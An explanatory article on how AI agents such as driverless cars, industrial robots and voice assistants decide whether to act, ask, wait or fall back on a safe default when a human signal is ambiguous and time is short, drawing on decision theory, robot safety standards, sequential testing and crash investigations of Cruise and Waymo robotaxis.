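# How AI agents should act when a human signal is ambiguous and time is short

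## The choice an agent faces and how to calculate it

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program or machine that chooses its own actions. Driverless cars, factory robots, voice assistants and programs that write software are all agents, and they have to work out what people want from what those people say and do. They often have to respond before the meaning is clear. Research on what an agent should do in that situation goes back at least to the early 1990s and draws on decision theory, robotics and the study of conversation.

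A driverless car detects a small wave from a pedestrian at the kerb. The wave could mean "you go" or "let me cross", or it could be for a friend across the road.

A worker reaches towards a moving robot arm. The worker may want the part in the arm's gripper, in which case the arm should hold the part out, or a screwdriver lying nearby, in which case the arm should keep clear.

A caller says "wait, no" while a voice assistant is completing a purchase. The caller may want to cancel, or may be talking to a child in the same room.

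### Signals, ambiguity and deadlines

A signal is anything a person says or does that an agent must interpret to learn what the person wants or will do next. The worker's reach counts, even if the worker doesn't mean to tell the robot anything. A signal is ambiguous when it fits two or more intentions that call for different actions. So if "wait, no" could mean "wrong colour" or "wrong size", but the assistant should hold the order either way, it has nothing to resolve yet.

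Writers on robotics often confuse ambiguity with vagueness and with uncertainty in general. Sun, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Ambiguity in Human-Robot Interaction*, separate the three by their causes. "Pick up the apple on the table" is ambiguous if the table holds several apples. "Clean this table thoroughly" is vague because it doesn't specify how clean the table must be. An order to fetch a toy car from under the table has one meaning, but it leaves a robot uncertain if it cannot see under the table. The remedies also differ. The robot fetching the toy car should move to get a better view, while the robot facing several apples needs more information about the person.

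Real signals can be very slight. *Gesture Matters* (2026) classifies a hand raised overhead as usually asking a driver to stop and a hand raised to head height as usually thanking or greeting, so a few centimetres can change the meaning. *Understanding Pedestrian Gesture Misrecognition* (Tran, Yu and colleagues, 2025) examined 346 short traffic videos and found explicit gestures towards the vehicle in only 23. The researchers showed frames from those 23 to a general-purpose OpenAI model, which missed the gesture or judged it unclear in 21. The model dates from January 2025 and was not built for driving, so its failure rate is weak evidence about cars on the road now. The researchers' own observations of the gestures are more lasting. Most of the gestures the model failed on were small and quick, many of them at waist or chest height, and a researcher could not see one nod labelled in the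 dataset even after repeated viewing.

Voice agents face a version of this problem when a person talks over them, because the sound may be an interruption, a listener's "mm-hm" or a remark to somebody else. In one simulated conversation from *τ-Voice* (2026), a test of voice agents, the agent correctly kept talking through an "mm-hm" but wrongly talked over a real interruption and answered a remark meant for someone else. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested six voice systems on recordings of real speakers, some of whom changed a request in mid-sentence. The best system handled fewer than 59% of those changes correctly. Some systems also called outside software before the speaker had finished, at rates ranging from 11% to 42%.

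Deadlines make early calls like these risky. A deadline is the moment after which an option is lost or an outcome can't be changed. For the caller, it may be the moment the payment goes through. For the worker, it is the last moment the arm can stop before reaching the hand. The car at the kerb may have no sharp deadline, only a delay cost, which is the value lost when the agent acts later than it could have.

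Time scales range from milliseconds to hours. In conversation the usual gap between speakers is about 200 milliseconds, close to the fastest a human can react to anything. Finding a word takes 600 milliseconds or more, so people start planning a reply while the other person is still talking, as *Gesture, spatial cognition and the evolution of language* explains. A more recent comparison of 24 languages, which the review *Human turn-taking development* cites, put the average gap at only 59 milliseconds. The voice systems that Lin and colleagues tested took between 4 and 10 seconds to answer. A software agent may work for hours on one instruction, and it faces a deadline whenever it does something hard to undo.

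### Five options

Faced with an ambiguous signal, an agent can do one of five things.

- It can fall back on a conservative default, a fixed response such as stopping, slowing or doing nothing. The car stays where it is.
- It can wait for more evidence and keep its other options open. The robot tracks the hand for another tenth of a second.
- It can ask. The assistant says, "Shall I cancel the order?"
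- It can make a test action, a small reversible move made partly to see how the person reacts. The car creeps forward, and the pedestrian either steps back or steps out.
- It can act on the likeliest reading and accept correction, meaning whatever the person then says or does to show that the agent misread them.

Waiting and falling back can look the same to an observer at first, but they differ at the deadline. If the agent is still waiting then, the outcome is whatever happens when nobody acts. For the car, that is usually harmless. For the voice assistant, the purchase may go through, and a robot arm already in motion may keep moving. Doing nothing is therefore not always the cautious choice, and a designer has to state what happens if the agent does nothing before comparing that option with others.

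### From signal to belief

An agent's belief is the set of probabilities it assigns to the possible intentions. When evidence arrives, the agent should update these probabilities by Bayes' rule, which makes an intention more probable if the evidence is more common among people who have that intention than among people who do not.

Suppose the car starts with even odds between "you go" and "let me cross". The pedestrian then takes a step back from the kerb. If people waving a car on step back four times as often as people who want to cross, the odds become four to one, a probability of 0.8 for "you go". If the pedestrian then looks down at a phone, and that is twice as common among people waving a car on, the odds become eight to one, or 0.89. This multiplication is valid only if the two clues are independent given the pedestrian's intention. Somebody who has stepped back is probably more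 likely to look at a phone whatever they intend, in which case an agent that counts both clues at full strength will be overconfident.

The system in *Joint Prediction of Human Motions and Actions in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) keeps updating its estimate of which of several targets a person is reaching for while their hand is still moving. A robot with such an estimate can move into a safe posture before it knows where the reach will end.

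How confident an agent needs to be before it acts depends on the action. A probability of 0.8 is enough for opening a calendar window but far too low for driving into somebody's path.

### Horvitz's thresholds

The standard way for an agent to choose among its options dates from a 1999 paper by Horvitz, a computer scientist at Microsoft Research. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* compared options by expected utility, which is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. Horvitz illustrated the method with LookOut, an assistant for the Outlook email program. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule something because of it, using a text classifier trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. LookOut then did nothing, asked the user,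 or filled in an appointment.

Write *p* for the probability, given the evidence, that the user wants the action, and *u* for the worth of an outcome on a scale from 0 to 1. Then:

- value of acting = *p* × *u*(act, wanted) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(act, unwanted)
- value of not acting = *p* × *u*(not act, wanted) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(not act, unwanted)
- value of asking = *p* × *u*(ask, wanted) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(ask, unwanted)

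Each value plots as a straight line against *p*, and the agent should pick whichever line is highest. The lines for acting and not acting cross at an action threshold, the probability above which acting beats the alternative. A little algebra gives its position:

threshold = cost of a false action ÷ (cost of a false action + cost of a missed one)

The harm of a false action is how much worse it is to act than to hold back when the person did not want the action. The harm of a missed action is how much worse it is to hold back than to act when the person did want it. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two. For the car at the kerb, if waiting needlessly is a hundredth as bad as driving on wrongly, the threshold is 1 ÷ 1.01, or about 0.99. Whenever a collision is possible, the true ratio is surely smaller, so the threshold is even higher.

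Asking usually lies between the other two. A needless question annoys less than a needless action, and a welcome action is better without a question in front of it. So Horvitz arrives at two thresholds, one between doing nothing and asking, the other between asking and acting. Take a scheduling assistant with these illustrative values:

| Option | Action wanted | Action not wanted | Expected value |
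|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0 | *p* |
| Do not act | 0.4 | 1 | 1 − 0.6*p* |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 − 0.1*p* |

Not acting when the user wanted an appointment still scores 0.4, because the user can make the entry by hand. If the assistant cannot ask, it should act only when the probability that the user wants an appointment is above 0.625. If it can ask, it should do so when that probability is between 0.20 and 0.82, do nothing when it is lower, and make the appointment when it is higher.

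Horvitz also used design to change the values themselves. If LookOut could not tell which day a message referred to, it opened a view of the likely week and left the rest to the user, so even a poor guess saved some work. If the user ignored a question, LookOut waited for a time that depended on how likely the user was to want help, then made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. Features like these make mistakes less harmful, which lowers the threshold for trying to help. LookOut never became a product, according to Mutlu's *AI as Design Material*, but these lecture slides for a university design course still present its scheme as "act, ask, or wait".

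### What a shortage of time does to the thresholds

Suppose the delay from asking lowers the payoff by 0.1, whatever the answer. Asking is then best only when the probability is between 0.40 and 0.73. Of two assistants that would have asked without the delay, one that puts the probability at 0.8 should now act, and one that puts it at 0.3 should do nothing. Without the delay, asking has its largest lead over the alternatives, 0.2125, at a probability of 0.625. If the delay lowers the payoff by more than that, asking is never the best choice.

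Haste can also lower the value of doing nothing, since, as Horvitz points out, failing to provide a wanted service gets worse as the user becomes more rushed. If the user is running for a train and has no time to make the entry by hand, the value of not acting when action was wanted falls from 0.4 to 0. The threshold for acting then drops from 0.625 to 0.5, so an assistant that puts the probability that the user wants action at 0.55 should now go ahead instead of holding back. Under time pressure, inaction is often the option that loses value fastest, and the rule "when in doubt, do nothing" doesn't account for that loss.

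Mutlu similarly suggests, as a rule of thumb, that urgency shifts the balance towards acting. One example in the slides is the Apple Watch, which asks a wearer who seems to have fallen whether they are all right and calls the emergency services after 60 seconds without a reply. LookOut treated silence as a no, but the watch has good reason to treat it as a yes, because an injured person may be unable to answer and doing nothing could be fatal.

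The rule holds when delay reduces the value of doing nothing, but sometimes delay reduces the value of the action instead. If a late appointment is worth only 0.7 to the user who wanted it, and the other values in the table stay the same, the threshold for acting rises from 0.625 to 0.77. A designer who knows only that time is short cannot tell which way the threshold should move.

### What an answer is worth

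In the same example, a free, instant and perfectly reliable answer would let the assistant score 1 every time. Without an answer, its best expected score is the larger of *p* and 1 − 0.6*p*. The difference is the value of information, which is how much the agent expects learning something to improve its score, before subtracting any loss from the time or effort of learning it. This value is zero when the assistant is certain and peaks at 0.375 when *p* is 0.625, where acting and not acting have the same expected score.

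In the table, asking scores 0.2 below perfect when the user wanted the action and had to wait for it, and 0.1 below when the user did not want it and was interrupted. Asking is worthwhile when the value of information exceeds this loss, which again gives a range from 0.20 to 0.82. This assumes that the person answers correctly and in time. An unreliable answer is worth less, so the range for asking narrows from both ends.

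Uncertainty alone is therefore no reason to ask. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of assistants that act unprompted, states formally that information has no positive value if no answer would change the agent's belief, its permissions or the value of its later actions, though a question may still be worth asking out of politeness. The assistant that is unsure between "wrong colour" and "wrong size" doesn't need to find out before it puts the order on hold.

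An answer also loses value as the agent does work that depends on it. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) argue that for software agents, the value of an answer at a given point is at most its value at the start multiplied by the share of the work so far that does not depend on the missing fact. They tested this by withholding a fact from agents built on language models and supplying it partway through. On a set of short tool-using tasks, agents that learned the goal a tenth of the way in succeeded in at least one of three attempts 78% of the time, compared with 80% for agents that had full instructions from the start and 40% for agents that never learned the goal. The success rate fell to 50% when agents learned the goal 30% of the way in, and by 70% learning it no longer helped.

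Facts about which data to use kept some of their value until about halfway through the task. Agents that learned them at the 90% mark did worse than agents that never learned them (25% against 33%). In decision theory, free information cannot hurt an ideal agent, because it can ignore the information. These agents evidently did not ignore it, although some of the averages come from only a few tasks.

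### Utilities that decay

A fixed penalty of 0.1 is a crude model of delay. In *Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty*, Horvitz and Rutledge (1991) had already developed a more general one, in which the value of every outcome is a function of time. They used two simple forms. In the linear form, an outcome loses a fixed amount of value every second. In the exponential form, it loses a fixed proportion of its remaining value, so an outcome worth *u* at the start is worth *u* × e^(−*kt*) after *t* seconds, and a larger *k* means a more urgent case. Because the threshold for action depends on these values, it changes over time. A belief that was strong enough to justify action a moment ago can therefore become insufficient, even without new evidence about the person.

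Horvitz and Rutledge's test system, Protos, advised on medical emergencies. It computed the probability of a diagnosis by narrowing an upper and a lower bound, and after each step it estimated whether the benefit of further computing would outweigh the harm of the delay. In one case the patient had either heart failure, which is treated by removing fluid, or a dangerous loss of blood volume, which is treated by adding it. The wrong treatment can kill the patient. Protos computed for 115 seconds and recommended treating heart failure. Horvitz and Rutledge then changed the case so that the patient's blood pressure dropped sharply, which raised *k* from 0.001 to 0.008. This time Protos stopped after 30 seconds and recommended the same treatment.

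The formula shows why stopping early made sense. At the slower rate, a 115-second delay reduces the value of treating heart failure correctly by about 11%. At the faster rate, the same delay would have reduced it by 60%, compared with 21% for stopping at 30 seconds.

A robot watching a person's hand faces the same trade-off as Protos, although Protos was waiting for its own calculations rather than for a person. The robot can also fail in one of the same ways. Horvitz and Rutledge saw that an agent that looks only one step ahead, as Protos did, could keep judging the next moment of deliberation worthwhile while its overall prospects kept falling. They also found cases in which faster decay made Protos deliberate for longer, because the threshold moved with the narrowing bounds and stayed between them. Deciding sooner when a situation is more urgent is therefore a good guess about the best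 policy, but it does not always hold.

The numbers for this calculation are hard to get. Protos needed an emergency physician to state how much harm each delay would do, measured in one-in-a-million chances of death. Horvitz and Seiver (1997), in *Time-Critical Action*, proposed asking experts directly how the value of a few key outcomes changes over time, which avoids the need for a full model of how the situation will unfold.

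The approach carried over from medicine to office software. *Models of Attention in Computing and Communication*, by Horvitz, Kadie and colleagues, describes a notification system that values an alert by how much the user gains from getting the message now instead of finding it later, minus the harm from the disruption. A device could also hold a message until a good moment, as long as it delivered the message before a set deadline. Another of their systems, DeepListener, dealt with a problem close to the "wait, no" case. It estimated whether an utterance was meant for it and weighed the stakes of the command before choosing whether to act or check first.

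### Where a single threshold falls short

The table scores "do not act" as if the choice were final, but an agent that stays quiet now can often speak up a second later. Tang and colleagues' model includes the option of stepping in after further observation in the value of silence. For example, at a probability of 0.625, the table gives silence a value of only 0.625, but a short silence is worth nearly 1 if the user is about to make the answer obvious and the wait does no harm. The theory of sequential testing, which deals with when to stop collecting evidence, can help determine how long to keep watching.

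The threshold method also works with more than two options. Each extra option, such as a suggestion or a small test action, adds another line to the graph, and the best choice still changes only where lines cross. But a fixed cut-off on the probability of need is not always optimal, because two situations with the same probability can differ in how good the proposed help is or how much harm it could do.

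The reason behind a probability also matters. Suppose a home assistant puts the chance that its owner wants the blinds closed at 0.6. It may have watched the owner for months and found that the choice varies without a pattern. Or it may know nothing about this owner and be using a figure from other households. An, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Vision*, argue that the assistant should ask in the second case but stop asking in the first, because another answer would settle today's choice without helping it predict tomorrow's. It could make a reversible guess instead. The paper is a position paper and reports no experiment, but its argument follows from the value of information, since a question is more valuable if its answer will also improve later decisions.

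An agent should rule out some actions regardless of their expected value. In Tang and colleagues' scheme, it first removes every action it has no permission to take and every action whose chance of causing severe harm exceeds a fixed limit, then compares the expected values of the rest. Otherwise, a large enough benefit could outweigh a missing permission. The car at the kerb therefore rules out driving on while the risk of hitting the pedestrian is above the limit, however long the queue behind it, and chooses among the remaining options.

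## Falling back on a safe default

Designers choose a conservative default in advance, so an agent can use it without working out what the person wants. The driverless car at the kerb stays where it is, whatever the pedestrian's wave meant. Staying put protects the pedestrian just as well if the car's software is bad at reading gestures.

A default is also fast, which matters when a robot arm has only a fraction of a second to react to a hand in front of it. A rule with one trigger and one response takes little computation, and engineers can test it far more thoroughly than a model of human intentions.

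People nearby can learn what to expect from an agent that falls back on a safe default. A worker who knows that a robot arm always stops when a hand comes within half a metre can plan around that. An arm that might stop, swerve or hold out a part, depending on a probability the worker can't see, is harder to work beside, even if its choices are better on average.

The strongest argument for a safe default is that it can prevent irreversible harm, such as a collision, and can itself be reversed. A car that has stopped can watch for more evidence, creep forward, or set off again a second later, so a default often leaves time for a better response.

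### Treating a possible "stop" as a stop

These arguments are strongest when the signal might mean "stop". Suppose ignoring a real request to stop does 200 times as much harm as stopping needlessly. By the threshold formula, the agent should stop whenever the probability that the person wants it to is above 1 ÷ 201, or about 0.5%. After a raised palm, a shout or a muttered "wait", the probability will nearly always be higher than that. Better gesture recognition would rarely change the decision, so the agent gains little by studying the signal before it stops.

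A safe default causes many needless stops. An agent that always acts exactly at the threshold stops needlessly 200 times for every real request it obeys. On these figures the harms just balance, but only if the two-hundredth needless stop is no worse than the first. A worker whose robot halts at every cough may find a way to switch the feature off, and then the next real "stop" has no effect. Designers should therefore consider how people will react to the whole policy as well as the harm of each stop.

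Signals from passengers can also be ambiguous. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019), an industry working paper, lists a cabin fire and the threat of violence between passengers as reasons somebody might press a robotaxi's emergency stop button. The car may have no way to distinguish a fire from a nervous passenger's panic at that moment. It should stop in either case, unless stopping there would be dangerous, such as on a level crossing.

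"Stop" should also mean the least drastic action that will prevent the harm. When the caller says "wait, no", the voice assistant should hold the payment rather than cancel the order, because cancelling may lose the last item in stock. A robot arm carrying a heavy part has to stop without dropping it. *The new standards for industrial robots*, a guide from the machine-safety company IBF Solutions, explains that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, calls for a "normal stop" that does not release the load by accident.

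### Where a driverless car should stop

The minimal risk condition is a safe default that engineers have defined in detail for driverless cars. SAE International's *J3016* (2021), the standard for levels of driving automation, describes it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. At Levels 4 and 5, where no human has to take over, the driving system must be able to reach this condition by itself if a fault prevents it from driving reliably or if the car leaves the conditions it was designed for.

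An unclear wave would not usually call for a minimal risk condition. J3016 treats responses to events on the road, even urgent ones, as part of normal driving, so the car should respond to the wave by yielding or braking. The minimal risk condition is still relevant here because engineers have had to decide what makes a stop safe in order to apply it.

J3016 allows a car to fall back by stopping in its path, leaving the traffic lane or driving itself back to a depot. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium preferred parking outside the lane, but accepted a stop in the lane if the car could do no better, for instance because of a broken axle or a flooded road. A default is of little use if the agent cannot carry it out at any moment. The consortium also wanted every vehicle to keep enough power in reserve to brake from full speed, and to stay still afterwards without power.

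The best default an agent can manage may still be unsafe. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) published an example in which a car hits a deer, loses critical sensors and can no longer tell whether its way to the shoulder is clear. Stopping in the lane may be the best option left, but the driving system has still failed, because the road and the rest of the car would have allowed a stop on the shoulder. The article proposes two terms, an "attainable" condition that takes the system's own faults into account and an "expected" one that does not. If systems were judged only by the attainable condition, one that could only stop in its lane would always pass.

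UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving in June 2026. They take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). The rules use the term "mitigated risk condition", which is a weaker claim than "minimal". According to a summary of draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the car should end up fully stopped with its parking brake on. It may stop in its lane, on the shoulder, off the highway or in the nearest parking spot, depending on the situation and on what the system can do.

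Under SAE's proposal *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), the system must at least aim for a safe stopping place that complies with traffic rules once the car has left its designed conditions. But the regulation does not define an unsafe stopping place. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal on the reporting rules, adds that manufacturers need not report a fallback that ends in such a place or causes conflicts on the way to a stop. Regulators may therefore find it hard to learn how often the fallback itself causes problems.

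### Stops and speed limits for robots

Factory robots have had defaults for much longer, and ISO 10218 makes several of them mandatory. In a protective stop, a safety device such as a light curtain detects a person and the robot stops the dangerous movements that the device guards against. An emergency stop halts all dangerous movements, usually because somebody has pressed a button. According to IBF Solutions, the standard's default reliability requirement is level d for the protective stop and level c for the emergency stop, on a scale rising from a to e. The higher level makes sense for the protective stop because it has to work even when nobody has noticed the danger.

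The robot must also have a reduced-speed function that limits it to 250 millimetres per second. At that speed an arm travels 2.5 centimetres in a tenth of a second, so a worker has a fair chance of pulling a hand away.

Other robots slow down or stop according to how close a person is, a method called speed and separation monitoring. The required gap is roughly the total distance the person and the robot could cover before the robot stops. Suppose a hand approaches at 2 metres per second while the arm moves towards it at 1 metre per second, and the arm needs 0.1 seconds to react and 0.2 seconds to brake. The hand covers 60 centimetres in that time and the arm another 20, so the robot must begin to stop when they are 80 centimetres apart. If the arm moves at only 0.25 metres per second and brakes equally hard, 33 centimetres is enough. Real systems add a margin for sensor error.

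None of this requires the robot to identify what the worker is reaching for. Some robots work without fences and instead limit their force and pressure so that an accidental touch does not injure anyone. For these limits, the standard distinguishes between a body part that the robot pushes aside and one that it clamps against something. Stopping is not enough when a body part is clamped, because an arm that stops while pressing a hand against a table may keep pressing.

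ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025) covers only workplaces that bar or restrict public access. It leaves out household robots, healthcare robots and service robots that the public can approach, so its rules may not suit a robot that hands things to a child in a kitchen.

### Slowing down early

Slowing down is a milder default than stopping, and an agent can do it before any signal arrives. A collision in Santa Monica, California, shows why slowing down early matters. On the morning of 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi dropped off a passenger at an elementary school, turned a corner and drove past a queue of cars. A nine-year-old got out of the last car and ran into the road between it and a large SUV. The taxi braked but hit the child, who reported minor injuries.

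According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report by the US transport accident investigator, the car had been driving at 17 mph where the limit was 25 mph. About 40 feet further back, the limit was 15 mph. The car's speed was legal, but the US road safety regulator opened its own investigation into whether it "exercised appropriate caution" near a school at drop-off time (NHTSA, *ODI Resume*, 2026). Other children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles were nearby. The child gave no signal that the car could have interpreted in advance, but the surroundings made it more likely that a child would run out.

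A rough calculation shows what a lower speed can achieve. Suppose a child appears 6 metres ahead, and the car takes half a second to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared. (These are not the figures from Santa Monica.)

- At 17 mph, the car needs 7.9 metres to stop and hits the child at about 12 mph.
- At 15 mph, it needs 6.6 metres and hits the child at about 6 mph.
- At 10 mph, it needs 3.7 metres and stops with more than 2 metres to spare.

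Slowing down also gives the car more time to decide. If the child is standing in plain view at the kerb 20 metres ahead, a car doing 17 mph has 1.6 seconds before it must brake to stop in time. At 10 mph it has 3.7 seconds, in which the child may step back or look up. The slower speed adds about nine seconds to every hundred metres, which is easy to justify outside a school at half past eight in the morning but much harder to justify on every street all day.

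### The Cruise crash

A default can cause serious harm if it is based on a mistaken understanding of the scene. This happened with a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from two reports that Cruise commissioned.

The Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light. After the light turned green, a woman walked onto the crossing on the far side of the junction, against the pedestrian signal. The Cruise software predicted that she would leave the car's lane in time, and the car accelerated throughout the 2.6 seconds she was in that lane. She then stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her and threw her into the path of the Cruise car.

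| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman |
| −0.78 | She enters the Cruise car's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead; braking now would prevent any contact |
| −0.25 | The software commands braking and steering |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph, and the software classifies the collision as a side impact |
| 0.23 | A front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops with her underneath |
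| 1.83 | The car sets off again to reach a minimal risk condition and drags her along |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect and see the car already pulling over |
| 5.8 | The software detects a slipping wheel and begins to slow the car down |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest about 20 feet further on |

According to Cruise, the software pulled over instead of making an emergency stop because it had classified the collision as a side impact. An error in its map also contributed. The car was already in the outermost lane, but the software did not detect this and tried to move over. The dragging could have continued for up to 100 feet if the woman's legs had not made the wheel slip.

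After the first stop, the software had two defaults: stay still or pull over. It chose to pull over, which was safe only if nobody was underneath the car, while staying still required no information about the woman. Koopman argues that a car should not move after a collision until it is clear where every vulnerable person is, and that a short wait for remote assistance is justified even if the car blocks traffic. The Cruise car waited a twentieth of a second. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, so waiting until somebody could look at the scene would probably have delayed traffic very little.

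Koopman suspects that public anger over earlier Cruise cars blocking streets pushed the designers towards moving off quickly. If so, they were responding to a real problem, but they gave it weight in a situation where moving could do far more harm than blocking a street. Factory engineers have long treated restarting as a separate danger. The ISO standard has separate provisions on restart interlocks, which keep a machine from moving again until somebody resets it.

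Events in Santa Monica followed the order that Koopman recommends. The Waymo car stopped in its lane. A remote worker called the emergency services and only later directed the car to the kerb. It was an easier case, because the child had already got up and walked away. NHTSA is also examining what the car did after the impact.

The crash is also an argument for defaults. California law requires drivers to slow down when approaching a pedestrian on a crossing. The Cruise car relied on its prediction of where the woman would walk and more than doubled its speed while she was in its lane. A fixed rule to slow down for anyone on a crossing would have worked without that prediction and given the car more time to react when the prediction no longer applied.

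### The freezing robot problem

An agent that stops whenever it cannot rule out harm may hardly move. Trautman and Krause (2010) named this the freezing robot problem in *Unfreezing the Robot*. A robot crossing a crowded room predicts where each person will walk, and the further ahead it predicts, the larger the area each person might occupy. In a dense enough crowd, these areas cover every route, so the robot rates them all unsafe and either stands still or makes unnecessary evasive movements.

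The robot's uncertainty about each person compounds as the number of people grows. Suppose it will take a route only if the chance that the route stays clear is at least 95%. If five people each have a 20% chance of stepping into the route, independently of one another, the chance that it stays clear is 0.8^5, or about 33%. To reach 95%, the robot would have to be about 99% sure that each person will stay out.

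Trautman and Krause argued that better sensors and better predictions would not be enough to solve the problem. Even with perfect predictions of where everyone would walk in its absence, a robot could find no gap in a dense crowd. People get through such crowds by making room for each other, and a planner that treats them as moving obstacles leaves this out. Trautman and Krause therefore modelled the robot's path and the people's paths jointly, so that the robot's plans could account for people adjusting to it. In 488 later trials among real crowds, Trautman, Ma and colleagues (2015) found that a planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as their best cooperative planner.

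In a crowd, Tang and colleagues' fixed limit on the chance of severe harm may leave standing still as the only allowed action. This is a weakness because standing still is not necessarily safe either, since people can trip over a robot that stops in front of them. Standing still should have to pass the same test as moving. On the road, stopping can also harm people the agent never encounters, as when robotaxis stalled in a San Francisco power cut.

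### Pedestrians who know the car will yield

When a default is predictable, people can work around it more easily, but they can also take advantage of it. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) analyses a car and a pedestrian meeting at a crossing as a game of chicken. Each would prefer to go first, but the outcome is worst for both if neither gives way.

Suppose crossing now saves the pedestrian ten seconds, and being hit would be a million times as bad as losing those ten seconds. Crossing is then worth it only if the chance that the driver fails to stop is below about one in a million. Human drivers may be drunk or looking at a phone, so the pedestrian cannot count on that and usually waits. If a car is known to yield every time, the chance is close to zero, so the pedestrian should always cross. The car's best response is to yield, so neither side has a reason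 to change, and on a busy street the car may not move for minutes.

Millard-Ball thought this could make city centres better for walking, but could also put people off driverless cars because they would be slow. Several assumptions in his model may not hold. Pedestrians have to recognise a driverless car and trust it to see them. Stepping out remains dangerous while human drivers share the road, and many people wait out of habit or courtesy. But designers can't simply restore the old deterrent, because it was a real chance of being hit.

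### Several defaults instead of one

Defenders of conservative defaults can accept much of this criticism, because a safe default can vary with the circumstances. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society article describes a hierarchy of stopping places that might qualify as minimal risk in different situations, from the traffic lane to a narrow or wide shoulder to the front of a hospital emergency department. The draft UN guidance includes a similar range. A robot arm can also slow down at one distance and stop at another.

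Graded defaults make caution less disruptive. A car can slow for a person standing at the kerb and stop only for one who steps out, so a wave or a feint no longer stops traffic. Waymo has gone further and made its cars more assertive. In a crowd, a robot that slows to walking pace or less can keep moving where an all-or-nothing rule would make it stop, because at low speed a touch does little harm and the robot can stop within centimetres.

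The drawback is that the agent must again read the scene correctly to choose a default, and the Cruise software chose wrongly. Designers can limit this risk by requiring only weak evidence for the agent to switch to a more cautious default, but strong evidence for it to leave that default. A car that hit something it could not identify would then stay where it was until a person had looked.

Even that rule needs exceptions, because the most cautious response depends on the location. A car that stops on a level crossing or in an underpass that is filling with water puts its passengers in danger. Designers have to identify such places in advance and give the car a different default there, such as not entering until the way out is clear.

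## Waiting for more evidence

A conservative default lets an agent respond without interpreting the signal, whereas an agent that waits is still trying to interpret it and often needs only a moment. The pedestrian who waved at the car soon steps off the kerb or turns away. The worker's hand may start midway between the part and the screwdriver, but half a second later it is almost touching one of them. The caller who said "wait, no" adds that they were talking to their son.

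Watching also requires no response from the person. A question interrupts them and a test action makes them react, but a worker may never notice a robot tracking their hand for another tenth of a second.

An agent that commits too early makes false starts. A robot arm that moves towards the wrong spot has to stop and come back, and the worker has to keep clear of it. In conversation, a false start can also keep the agent from getting the evidence it needs. If a voice assistant interrupts a speaker mid-sentence, the speaker may stop talking, and the assistant never hears the rest.

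Waiting makes sense only while new evidence is still arriving and the agent's other options are still open.

### Wald's sequential test

Statisticians have long studied when to stop gathering evidence. *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) describes a method first used in factory quality control. An inspector tests items from a batch one at a time and stops as soon as the results are clear enough, rather than testing a fixed number.

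The sequential probability ratio test compares two hypotheses. After each observation, the agent updates its odds by Bayes' rule, and it stops observing when its belief in either hypothesis crosses a bound.

Suppose the robot starts with even odds between the part and the screwdriver, and glances at the worker's hand every 0.2 seconds. Each glance indicates the right object two times out of three, so it doubles the odds on whichever object it indicates. The robot acts only once its belief in one object passes 95%, or odds of 19 to 1.

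| Glances in a row that agree | Time | Odds | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 s | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 2 | 0.4 s | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 3 | 0.6 s | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| 4 | 0.8 s | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| 5 | 1.0 s | 32 to 1 | 97% |

The robot needs a lead of five glances toward one object, because a glance that points the other way cancels an earlier one. If the first five glances agree, this takes one second. Glances this unreliable seldom do, so it takes 14 glances on average, or 2.8 seconds. The robot then picks the right object 97% of the time. A robot that always used a fixed number of glances and went with the majority would need 31 to be as accurate.

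In *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, Wald and Wolfowitz (1948) proved that no other test with error rates at least as low as the sequential probability ratio test's needs fewer observations on average.

Five camera frames of the same half-hidden hand are not independent evidence, though, so 97% confidence based on them would be far too high.

### Why the bound should loosen near a deadline

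Now suppose the robot must choose within 0.6 seconds, which leaves time for three glances. All three agree in only a third of cases, which brings the robot's belief to 89%. In the rest they split two to one, which leaves it at 67%. A robot that waited for 95% would therefore miss the deadline every time.

Working backwards gives the best plan. Suppose that the two possible mistakes are equally harmful, that missing the deadline is as bad as making either one, and that a short delay does almost no harm in itself.

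- After the third glance there is no more evidence to come, so the robot should act on the likelier reading, even at 67%.
- After the second glance, the robot should act if the two agree, because a third could not tip the balance the other way. If they disagree, it should wait for the third.
- After the first glance, the robot should wait, because two more could reverse its choice.

So a belief of 67% is too weak after one glance but strong enough after three. A robot that follows this plan is right 74% of the time, compared with 67% if it acts on the first glance.

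Frazier and Yu proved a general version of this result in *Sequential Hypothesis Testing under Stochastic Deadlines*. In their model, the agent receives a small penalty for each observation and another for missing the deadline. The best upper and lower bounds move towards each other over time and eventually meet, including for many kinds of deadline whose time the agent does not know.

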